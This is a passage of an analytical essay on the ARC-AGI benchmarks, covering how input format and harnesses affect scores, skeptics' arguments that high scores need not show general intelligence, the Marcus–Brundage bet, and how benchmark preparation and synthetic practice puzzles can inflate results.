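In one replay of a public game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the real rule, and the model kept acting on its theory until the run ended. An agent that processed one month's invoices correctly by luck could fail the same way when the next month's were different.

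ARC Prize argues from the resemblance between the games and work, and gives no data showing that agents which fail the games also fail at work in this way. The GDPval and coding results are evidence against a strong version of this argument, because the same generation of models did badly on the games and well on a wide range of practical tasks. They are less evidence against a weaker version, that models can do most tasks but can't work unsupervised in a job for months.

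Invention is harder to judge. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were still "well outside our reach". An internal OpenAI model has since disproved a well-known conjecture in discrete geometry. In a statement published by OpenAI, the mathematician Noga Alon called the solution an "outstanding achievement" and praised its clever use of algebraic number theory. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them has already improved on the model's construction. The model solved an important problem with tools from another part of mathematics, but it did not create a new field. It was also working on a problem where proofs can be checked, and the foundation expects AI to do well in such settings.

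The disagreement depends on how much valuable work is unfamiliar, and on whether people can separate out the unfamiliar part and do it themselves. If they can, AI could transform the economy while learning much less efficiently than people do. If unfamiliar problems turn up throughout almost every job and AI systems don't detect them, people will have to supervise nearly everything and the gains will be limited. Full automation of human work is more likely to require efficient learning, because nobody would be left to handle unfamiliar problems.

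### When the format causes the failure

A model may score low on the games because it misreads the grid or because the harness discards what it has worked out. The argument so far depends on treating a low score as a sign that the model could not learn them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning by testing models that take images as input on three sets of ARC-style puzzles. In their two-stage method, a model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. This produced significantly better results than giving the same model only the images. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair performed nearly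 as well as the strong model alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception.

The 80% figure probably overstates the role of perception. The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so an answer with both a perception error and a reasoning error counted as a perception failure. The prompts also told the describing model to look for features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. ARC-AGI deliberately tests the ability to notice some of these features, since seeing a group of cells as one object is among its core knowledge priors.

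Vision-language models can be bad at locating cells in a grid. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested Claude Opus on grids of 15 by 15 black and white squares. Its F1 score, which combines the share of black cells it found with the share of its reported cells that were black, was 29.6%. Adding gridlines raised this only to 32.6%. Reporting every cell as black would score 40% on a grid with a quarter of its cells filled.

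ARC Prize usually gives models text, which avoids this problem but creates others. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing the grids as text and found that a poor choice reduced performance by around 10%, and that some compact formats did much worse. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), which used grids of letters, removing the spaces between letters helped models on one task but made their accuracy on another fall faster as the grids grew. Without spaces, the software that splits text into units for the model joined neighbouring letters into chunks.

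No input format is best for every task. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that simply replacing text with images lowered scores on ARC-AGI. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports the reverse for the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing the first level of a public game when it received the level as a 64 by 64 table of integers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 when it could also write and run code, compared with about 10 for a person. This was a single trial of one model on one level, so it shows that format can make a large difference, but not how often it does.

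Better formatting doesn't fix every failure. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), GPT-4 solved only 23 of the 50 easiest version 1 puzzles even when researchers described the grids as objects. When Beger and colleagues (2025) accepted correct answers in the wrong format in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, their overall results hardly changed. However, they found that models working from images sometimes stated the right rule and then produced the wrong grid.

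ARC Prize denies that perception or format held models back on version 3. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University, but stayed at 0.0% on another game with the same harness. The 97.1% score shows that a model can succeed through the existing interface when someone supplies a suitable strategy. But a person who writes a strategy can also tell the model what to look for, so the experiment does not show that perception is easy without that help.

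The replays are better evidence for ARC Prize's view. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It had the information it needed, but never combined it into a plan to turn the container and dip it to copy the target picture.

Lost memory could produce similar failures. The harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol's official score discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's two settings addressed both problems and raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as fair, as long as nobody had developed them for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

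Banwait lists a much higher score, a self-reported 99.99% for GPT-5.5 on the public games with the Provider Adapter harness. Nobody independent has certified this score, and it is hard to believe because OpenAI reported only 38.3% for a newer model with similar settings. If it were correct, the harness would mostly explain the mismatch in the spring between research ability and game scores.

Format and memory problems weaken the inference from a failure to a lack of intelligence. The previous section's calculation treated a failure as strong evidence because it assumed a general system would pass 95% of the time. That figure is too high for a test that hides the grid's shape in a list of numbers or deletes the solver's notes. A failure is stronger evidence if it persists when the model has a picture, a good text encoding and a working memory, and stronger still if the model also has tools.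 A person given 4,096 numbers and a pencil would probably sketch the grid, and a general system that can run code ought to think of doing the same. ARC Prize gave no such tools to the models that scored under 1% in the official spring tests.

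## Why do skeptics say a perfect score would not show general intelligence?

Skeptics can accept that every ARC-AGI score is accurate and still think a system without general intelligence could have achieved it. ARC Prize agrees that this is possible and has made some of the arguments itself.

### A small sample of intelligence

When GPT-6 Astra nearly completed version 3, ARC Prize wrote that the benchmark has a tightly bounded scope and format, with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In a closed-ended game, each level has a winning condition the software can check. Real decisions often lack both features. For example, a manager who hires one of two candidates never finds out how the other would have done.

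The games also leave out whole areas of human ability. The designers excluded language on purpose, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a system can follow an argument or explain itself. The closest the games come to social understanding is the idea that some objects pursue goals. The games don't test long projects either. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes. Players have to remember what they learned on earlier levels, but remembering one game helps little in the next because the designers try to make every game different.

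Adding more games of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose a model finishes all 55 semi-private games, and those games are a random sample of the ones the designers might have made. One could then be 95% confident that the model would fail at most about 5.3% of the rest. But that estimate applies only to games the designers might have made, so it can't be used to predict how well the model would negotiate a contract.

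Using ARC-AGI to predict general intelligence requires evidence that high scorers also do well at other things. Defenders of the benchmark can fairly reply that a test doesn't have to contain everything it predicts, and that leaving out language stops a model from using knowledge in place of reasoning. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke, but they trust it because researchers followed large numbers of patients and counted the strokes.

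*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the harder line that no result, even 100%, would show that a system is an AGI, and that a bad measure of intelligence is worse than none. It compares such a measure to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles each day. That would be a poor definition, but an imperfect measure can still provide evidence as long as nobody mistakes it for a definition. Someone who suddenly stopped smiling, for example, might have become unhappy.

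The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has warned that the names of benchmarks encourage people to overestimate what programs can do. In her 2021 essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she observed that researchers name tests after broad abilities such as reading comprehension, and that news reports then credit a program with the ability when it has only beaten the human score on one dataset, perhaps by using a shortcut. She also criticised the habit of calling each success on a narrow task a first step towards general AI, which assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Her warning about names applies to ARC-AGI, which has "AGI" in its name, although its hidden and varied puzzles make shortcuts harder to find than in an ordinary dataset.

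### The chess precedent

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was a reasonable guess at the time. According to Dr. Dobb's, Claude Shannon had calculated that a machine playing perfectly by checking every possible game would have to examine 10^120 of them, so a good player seemed to need something like a grandmaster's sense of which moves deserve attention. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the first program designed to imitate how grandmasters play.

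Newell and Simon also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks predictions about AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, mostly by methods that no grandmaster could use.

A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip lines of play that cannot change its choice. With 35 legal moves at each turn, looking eight turns ahead would mean scoring about 2.3 trillion positions. In the best case, pruning reduces this to about 3 million. Deep Blue combined this kind of search with special hardware that examined up to 200 million positions a second. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists Newell and Simon, whose inference this method proved wrong, among the inventors of alpha-beta pruning.

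Newell, Shaw and Simon badly underestimated how likely a machine without general intelligence was to play chess well. Skeptics suspect that people impressed by ARC-AGI scores are making the same mistake, and that the mistake will become obvious only once someone understands how the models solve the tasks.

The usual reply is that chess is a single task with public rules. Deep Blue's programmers could do much of the thinking before the match, whereas an ARC-AGI solver faces rules its developers have never seen. ARC Prize also tried to make the version 3 games different from one another. It asked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If the separate solutions had 1,000 lines each, a joint program of 1,000 lines or fewer would suggest the games were too similar.

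This makes ARC-AGI a better test of generality than chess. But all its games share a grid, a few actions and a short list of basic notions, so working out their rules could still be one skill, broader than chess but much narrower than intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, but it played only board games.

The comparison with chess is also weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that lead on version 3 can also write software and prove theorems. Skeptics who call these models narrow have to explain those abilities too.

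### Reasoning that depends on knowledge

ARC Prize denies that reasoning models are AGI, and one of its main reasons is that these models depend on knowledge of a field and on exact checks of their answers. *ARC-AGI-3* says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of a field.

The paper therefore rejects the popular description of language models as "jagged intelligence", meaning brilliant at some things and poor at others. It says the models still depend on task-specific training, but now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks, not just the task data. This training works much less well when no program can check the answer.

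Grid puzzles have exact answers, so skeptics say a model could solve all of them and still reason badly about unfamiliar problems whose answers are hard to check.

The contrast between models and people is probably too sharp. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but usually only about one person in ten gets it right. Many more succeed when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer, although the logic is the same. People, like models, reason better about familiar things, so the two may differ only in degree.

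The argument also dates from April 2026, when models could barely play version 3. Five months later, Astra succeeded at these games, which come without instructions. This is evidence against the claim that models can't reason outside the fields they know, unless Astra's training had included many similar games. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation.

### Marcus on reliability

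Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, thinks that success on checkable problems is weak evidence of reliability elsewhere. He wrote *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* before Astra's release, when OpenAI announced that the model had solved a set of open mathematical problems. In it, he accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. He thought they were treating excellence at some kinds of mathematics as a sign of excellence at science, or at everything.

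Marcus argues that mathematics is a special case because software can verify the answers and companies can easily generate huge numbers of problems with answers they know to be correct. Neither is true of military strategy. He also points to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but failed as a tool for treating cancer. He applied the same reasoning to ARC-AGI when Astra came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra's score impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

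A benchmark published in November gives him some support. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes Multimodal Knowledge Agent, a set of 200 tasks that Google DeepMind and the testing company Artificial Analysis modelled on professional work. In one task, the model receives plans for five floors of a building, along with sections and elevations. It has to find doors, windows and other elements that don't match between drawings, and prepare a presentation of the errors. Google estimates an experienced specialist would need three to eight hours for each task.

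Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 56.6% on the harder criteria, and Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 54.3%. Both models scored above 97% on version 3 of ARC-AGI. The 56.6% is a weighted average of the requirements the model met, not the share of projects it completed without errors. Some of the failures may come from misreading drawings rather than poor reasoning. Even so, a client who needed correct building plans could not rely on either model without checking its work.

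Marcus's charge of fallacy applies best to people who infer general intelligence from one success. Inferring it from success in many unrelated fields is ordinary induction, which can be wrong but is not a fallacy. Some of the work he considers uncheckable may also become checkable. DeepMind's benchmark has detailed criteria for judging each document, and a company could train a model on similar criteria, although they are less exact than a mathematical proof checker.

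### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has proposed a different standard. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence that AI was general. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* divides the tasks by the level of human ability they require.

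| Human level | Tasks, in brief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
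| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can verify |

The rules allow some tailoring to individual tasks at a reasonable cost, but not ten completely separate systems, one for each task. A panel of judges will decide the result. The loser will donate to a charity of the winner's choice, giving $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on these terms, so he was very confident. But in January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

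The bet is still open. On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Before Astra's release, he had said he would be surprised if it could do even five. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree with him about some tasks.

The video-game task is the closest to ARC-AGI, and Astra's score is good evidence of progress on that task. But the ARC games are short, wordless and turn-based, so a judge might also want to see the model learn a game with a story and fast action.

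The outlook may have changed for another task, translating human proofs into strict logic. In his essay on Astra, Marcus quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought this did not seem close to being solved. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If this is right, models can handle formal mathematics on a very large scale. But the bet requires them to translate existing proofs from ordinary language, and to succeed with all 20 papers, which come from different areas.

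The same newsletter says that AI remains remarkably bad at writing, so the books and screenplays seem further off. If AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, it can complete at most seven tasks, and Marcus wins.

### Do skeptics redefine intelligence after each success?

The research firm Forrester thinks Marcus has raised the standard too high. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says he helped develop one definition of AGI and then, after Astra, shifted the debate to the tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

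He published the tasks 20 months before Astra came out, which partly clears him, but Forrester is right that the standard is very high. Most people could not do the six tasks in the table's last two rows, so by this test they would not have general intelligence either. Completing eight tasks would be good evidence that a system is general, but failing would be weak evidence that it is not.

Forrester's own standard for AGI seems too low. It published its criteria in August 2025, before Astra, but its first stage of AGI only has to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. Many people would consider such a system useful but not general.

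AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists proposed tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game and says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It also notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman specified no definition or test when they suggested in September that AGI had arrived. After any result, both enthusiasts and skeptics can pick a test that supports their view. A standard is more credible if its author chose it before seeing the result.

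Marcus has a better record here than most participants in the debate. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against Musk's view of AI's future in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's later forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2025. If he is right that none had succeeded by September 2026, that forecast was correct. Chollet also set a standard in advance, although his is met only when people can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

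Another skeptic's forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, recommended watching the leaderboards for ARC-AGI versions 2 and 3 as the best way its author knew to quantify progress towards AGI. The post, written when version 2 was still hard, also said that solving version 2 would not make a system an AGI, but failing to solve it would show that the system was not one. By this standard, the scores of 2026 represent a great deal of progress but don't prove that AGI has arrived.

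*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* leaves less room for good news. It says that even a perfect score would not show AGI, but it also cites the GPT models' mostly flat results on version 2 to argue that progress on hard tasks had been slow. There is nothing wrong with treating failure as stronger evidence than success. But if failure lowers someone's estimate that a system is general, success has to raise it. The estimate before a test must equal the average of the possible estimates afterwards, weighted by the probability of each result:

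```
P(general) = P(pass) × P(general | pass) + P(fail) × P(general | fail)
```

Suppose a skeptic thinks a system has a 10% chance of being general and a 20% chance of passing the test. She also believes that failure would prove it was not general. A pass would then raise her estimate to 10% divided by 20%, or 50%. If she had instead given the system a 95% chance of passing, a pass would raise her estimate only to about 10.5%.

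## Can a high score come from preparing for the benchmark?

A system without general intelligence could get a high ARC-AGI score by practising for the test. Its developers could also work out strategies in advance and write them into the software around it. ARC Prize believes preparation has helped models on the first two versions, though it does not know by how much.

### How a score comes apart from the ability

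In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. In all of them, someone has a goal but has to rely on a proxy that is easier to measure. Here the goal is general intelligence and the proxy is an ARC-AGI score.

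Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the proxy is imperfect, even if nobody tries to influence it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but their lead in skill will be smaller than their lead in height. ARC-AGI scores depend partly on general ability and partly on other things, such as luck and skill with coloured grids. If the two parts are independent and vary equally between models, only about 10 points of a 20-point lead over the average come from general ability. Luck can also affect which result people quote. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter harness and got scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. The 99.9% came from the third-highest level, so luck may account for a little of it.

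Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among people who have never seen the puzzles, those who solve them quickly may well be good at other unfamiliar problems too. None of those people has practised on a million similar puzzles, so a high score may not indicate the same ability in a model that has.

In causal Goodhart, the person who relies on the proxy changes it by intervening. Suppose a team that wants to build general intelligence notices that its model misreads grids and trains it to read them better. The model reads grids better and its score rises, but it is no better at working out rules. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which makes their marks on one test less predictive of their marks on another.

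Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. ARC Prize wants to inform the public, while an AI company also wants publicity and customers. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in the documents accompanying their models that year, so a good score has commercial value. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. The nearest equivalent here is a company that mass-produces practice puzzles.

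### Learning the answers and learning the exam

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize distinguishes two kinds of overfitting to its games.

Task-specific overfitting means that the system's makers already knew the games they tested it on. They may have trained a model on those games, or someone who had played them may have designed the harness. The extreme case is the program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

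Domain-specific overfitting means building a system for ARC-like games in general, for example by training it on many imitations or writing a harness full of strategies that suit such games. The system is more like a student who has spent a year studying only for one exam and knows what kind of questions to expect, though she hasn't seen the questions themselves.

Hidden puzzles expose the first kind of overfitting but not the second. A model that has learned how ARC-AGI puzzles usually work will also do well on the hidden ones, so by the ordinary definition it has not overfitted. The problem appears only when someone uses its score to predict how it will do at something else. ARC Prize counts this as overfitting because it wants to know how a system handles a field that neither the system nor its developers prepared for.

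### Making practice puzzles by the million

Developers do not need to write imitation puzzles by hand. ARC Prize describes a loop in which a model does most of the work:

1. The model invents new puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI.
2. It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A reliable checker tests the answers.
4. The developers train the model on the reasoning it produced, then repeat the process.

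In the puzzle from the first section, the tallest bar turns red. A model could easily vary it so that the shortest bar turns red, or the tallest bar moves to the edge. Answers to the new puzzles are easy to check because each rule can be written as a short program that computes the right output for any grid.

In an invented example with 50 ways to pick out an object and 50 things to do to it, there would be 2,500 one-step rules, and a model could practise all of them. There would be 6.25 million two-step rules and about 15.6 billion three-step rules. Practice can therefore cover a much larger share of simple puzzles than of compound ones. For the same reason, version 2, with its longer rules, should have been harder to prepare for than version 1.

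ARC Prize thinks the loop can produce millions of puzzles, enough that a new puzzle will usually resemble ones the model has practised. The model then has little or nothing to work out during the test. It may only have to recognise which familiar kind of rule applies, even though it has not memorised the answer.

More examples of a known rule are less useful than new rules. Two public collections of programs, RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, generate fresh grids for existing version 1 puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used about 250 such examples per puzzle. Training on them would give a model many new grids, such as ones with bars of different heights, but no new rules. It could teach the model core notions and how to read grids, but it would not cover hidden puzzles that follow other rules.

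Nvidia's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with a small model and deliberate preparation. The model had 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The team relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and also used test-time training, building on a leading entry from 2024. NVARC scored 24% on the private version 2 puzzles, and the runner-up scored about 17%. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. NVARC reached almost two-thirds of that score for 20 cents a puzzle, although on a different hidden set.

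*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. It takes this as confirmation that machine reasoning still depends on knowledge. The result partly supports that view, because a person can solve version 2 puzzles with far less practice. But it also shows the limits of preparation, since NVARC still failed on three-quarters of the test, and some of its success must have come from test-time training.

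### Have the leading commercial models practised?

The best-known evidence comes from ARC Prize's verification of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on version 2. The model referred to a target as "Green (3)" and a pattern as "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. The model is unlikely to have taken the code from a common convention. In the standard numbering of terminal colours, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

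ARC Prize concluded that ARC data is well represented in the underlying model. That is hard to dispute, but the puzzles and the software for displaying them have been public since 2019, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages. Knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize wrote that it could not tell whether the overfitting it suspected was incidental or intentional, or precisely how much it helped.

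OpenAI trained o3 on the public version 1 puzzles. Beger and colleagues cite a similar report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and think other leading models have probably had the same exposure. The training set has only 400 puzzles, so knowing whether a company used them is less useful than knowing how many imitations it generated. A company could truthfully say that its model had never seen a hidden puzzle even if the model had practised on a million similar ones.

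Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new ARC-style puzzles by hand and compared five models' results on these puzzles and on the public training puzzles. Each model had one attempt at each answer, and the researchers ran both tests twice.

| Model | Public version 1 training puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% |
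| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% |

We would expect this pattern if the models had practised on the public puzzles, but the new puzzles are probably also harder. The researchers place them between versions 1 and 2 in difficulty. They kept a puzzle if at least one colleague could solve it, and did not test the puzzles on members of the public.

The drops also differ greatly between models. The top three scored within 5 points of one another on the old puzzles but were spread over 33 points on the new ones. GPT-5.4 may have relied more on familiarity than Opus 4.6 did. But the old puzzles may also have been too easy to show real differences in ability, and Opus 4.6 used roughly twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the new puzzles as GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

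### One harness on two games

A harness can also include human preparation. Before version 3 launched, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not been able to see.

The Duke University harness let a model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves for relevant information. This helps considerably because keeping every 64 by 64 grid soon fills the model's context window. With the harness, the model solved all three development games in about as many actions as people needed.

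On other public games, results with the harness were either very good or very bad. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success with specially engineered harnesses on known games does not carry over to unknown ones.

The two results do not fully support this conclusion. The Decoder described TR87, the game with the 97.1% score, as a known one, but it is not among the three games that ARC Prize says the researchers used. If the researchers had not seen it, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which would show that a harness can transfer, though unreliably. Either way, success on one game is a poor guide to success on the next, and averages over many unseen games are much more informative.

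It is also debatable how specific the Duke harness was. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes the team's agent as a coding agent that uses search and Python scripts to analyze game logs. Programmers use the same methods to debug software unrelated to games.

### How well do the defences work?

Keeping the puzzles hidden prevents developers from writing the answers into a system. This protection is weaker for the semi-private set, which might leak. Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Stanford's AIMS Lab notes on its page *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC Prize publishes results for each public game but only overall scores for the hidden ones. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether a model did well mainly on hidden games that resemble the public ones.

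For version 3, ARC Prize also chose hidden games whose mechanics mostly do not appear in the public set. This is a better defence against mass-produced imitations, because a model that practises on copies of the public games will meet few of the mechanics used in the hidden ones. The larger share of hidden games also helps. Version 3 has more than four hidden games for each public one, whereas version 2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one.

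But developers can also work from a description of the games, not just from examples. ARC Prize has published the list of core notions, the possible actions and the principle that later levels combine earlier lessons. A company could have a model generate thousands of varied games from these specifications. Some would probably resemble the hidden games, though coverage would be much less complete than for the grid puzzles.

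Cost reporting shows when a system succeeds by trying huge numbers of possibilities. In 2025 the company Poetiq built a harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on version 2 from 31% to 54%. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to $31, or 38 times as much.

Preparation lowers the reported cost of a test run, because a well-practised model needs less time on each puzzle and the cost of practice isn't included. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the cost of a version 1 puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 with o3 to $12 with GPT-5.2. They attribute this largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. Better reasoning or more practice could also make a model cheaper to run, and the cost alone doesn't show which did.

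The last defence is ARC Prize's ban on harnesses made for its benchmark. In spring 2026 the rule was stricter and allowed no harness at all. In a forum post, *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objected that this was like refusing to let models use chain of thought, or reasoning in writing before answering. ARC Prize has since relaxed the rule, as its Provider Adapter scores show.

People disagree about which harnesses are specific to the benchmark. Symbolica, an AI company, solved the same three games with a harness in which one model directs several others. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on Hacker News, the user lairv relayed the makers' claim that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. Another user worried that publishing those prompts would contaminate later models, which might learn the strategies from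 the web without anyone intending it.

The largest gap in the defences is that strategies for the games can enter a model through its training data, even though ARC Prize can refuse a harness that contains them. ARC Prize also can't see what tools a company runs behind its external interface. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges the problem with tools and says the official leaderboard will focus on systems that nobody has specially prepared. ARC Prize has to rely largely on what developers choose to disclose to apply that rule to training.

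### Is all preparation unfair?

Developers can reply that ARC Prize published the training puzzles for people to use. *ARC Prize 2025* states that the puzzles are meant to show the format and let systems learn the core notions. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic did nothing improper by training on them.

The report also says that it should not be possible to prepare for any of the puzzles in advance. The two statements are compatible if preparation stops at the basics. Learning that a group of cells can be one object is part of what the benchmark assumes, but practising nearly every rule a designer might think of defeats its purpose. There is no sharp boundary, but training on 400 public puzzles is closer to learning the basics, while training on millions of generated ones is closer to practising every rule.

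Another reply is that people also come prepared. Many adults who play an ARC-AGI game have played hundreds of other games, and all of them have spent years handling objects. The difference in preparation may be smaller when measured in hours than in puzzles. At 30 seconds each, a million version 1 puzzles would take a person about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, and a keen player could spend that long on video games by the age of thirty.

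This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that a machine start from nothing. But the player spent her hours on games that nobody had designed to resemble ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize tries to avoid similarities with existing games. If she does well, she has applied something she learned in one kind of activity to another. A model that has spent the same number of hours on imitations of the benchmark's puzzles has to generalize much less to do well. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for this difference.

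The third reply is that methods developed for a benchmark often become useful elsewhere. ARC Prize accepts this and gives chain of thought as its main example. In its account, chain of thought began as a harness that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, then became an internal project at OpenAI and finally part of the o1 model. ARC Prize expects the most general ideas from work on its games to be built into models in the same way.

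There are early signs of such spreading. Tufa Labs' entry, The Duck, won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition. It uses a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python, and ARC Prize noted its similarity to the Duke harness. Ideas also travel in the other direction. sethkarten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and improve its own prompt. Its developers tested it on two Pokémon games, without hand-made tools, before adapting it to ARC-AGI-3.

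Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a stronger claim, crediting the score to the same minimal harness that software developers use in their products. If so, a high score doesn't require strategies written for the games. However, the company is reporting on its own product. Outside companies can normally run only the public games themselves, so the result is probably not comparable with a verified score on hidden games.

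These examples show that work on a benchmark can produce general methods, but not that the work behind any particular rise in score did so. A company could also argue that the practice loop is a general method, since it can be run for any field with checkable answers, but that would make the company good at producing specialists. The model would show better evidence of general intelligence if it identified its own weakness, devised the practice and learned from it without its developers' help. Even then, a model that needed a million puzzles would be an inefficient learner by Chollet's measure.

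### How to tell general gains from targeted ones

Vahdati and colleagues could not tell whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because of contamination and tuning for the benchmark. They propose transfer between versions of the benchmark as the critical test. A system that has learned to work out unfamiliar rules should keep much of its score when the puzzles change.

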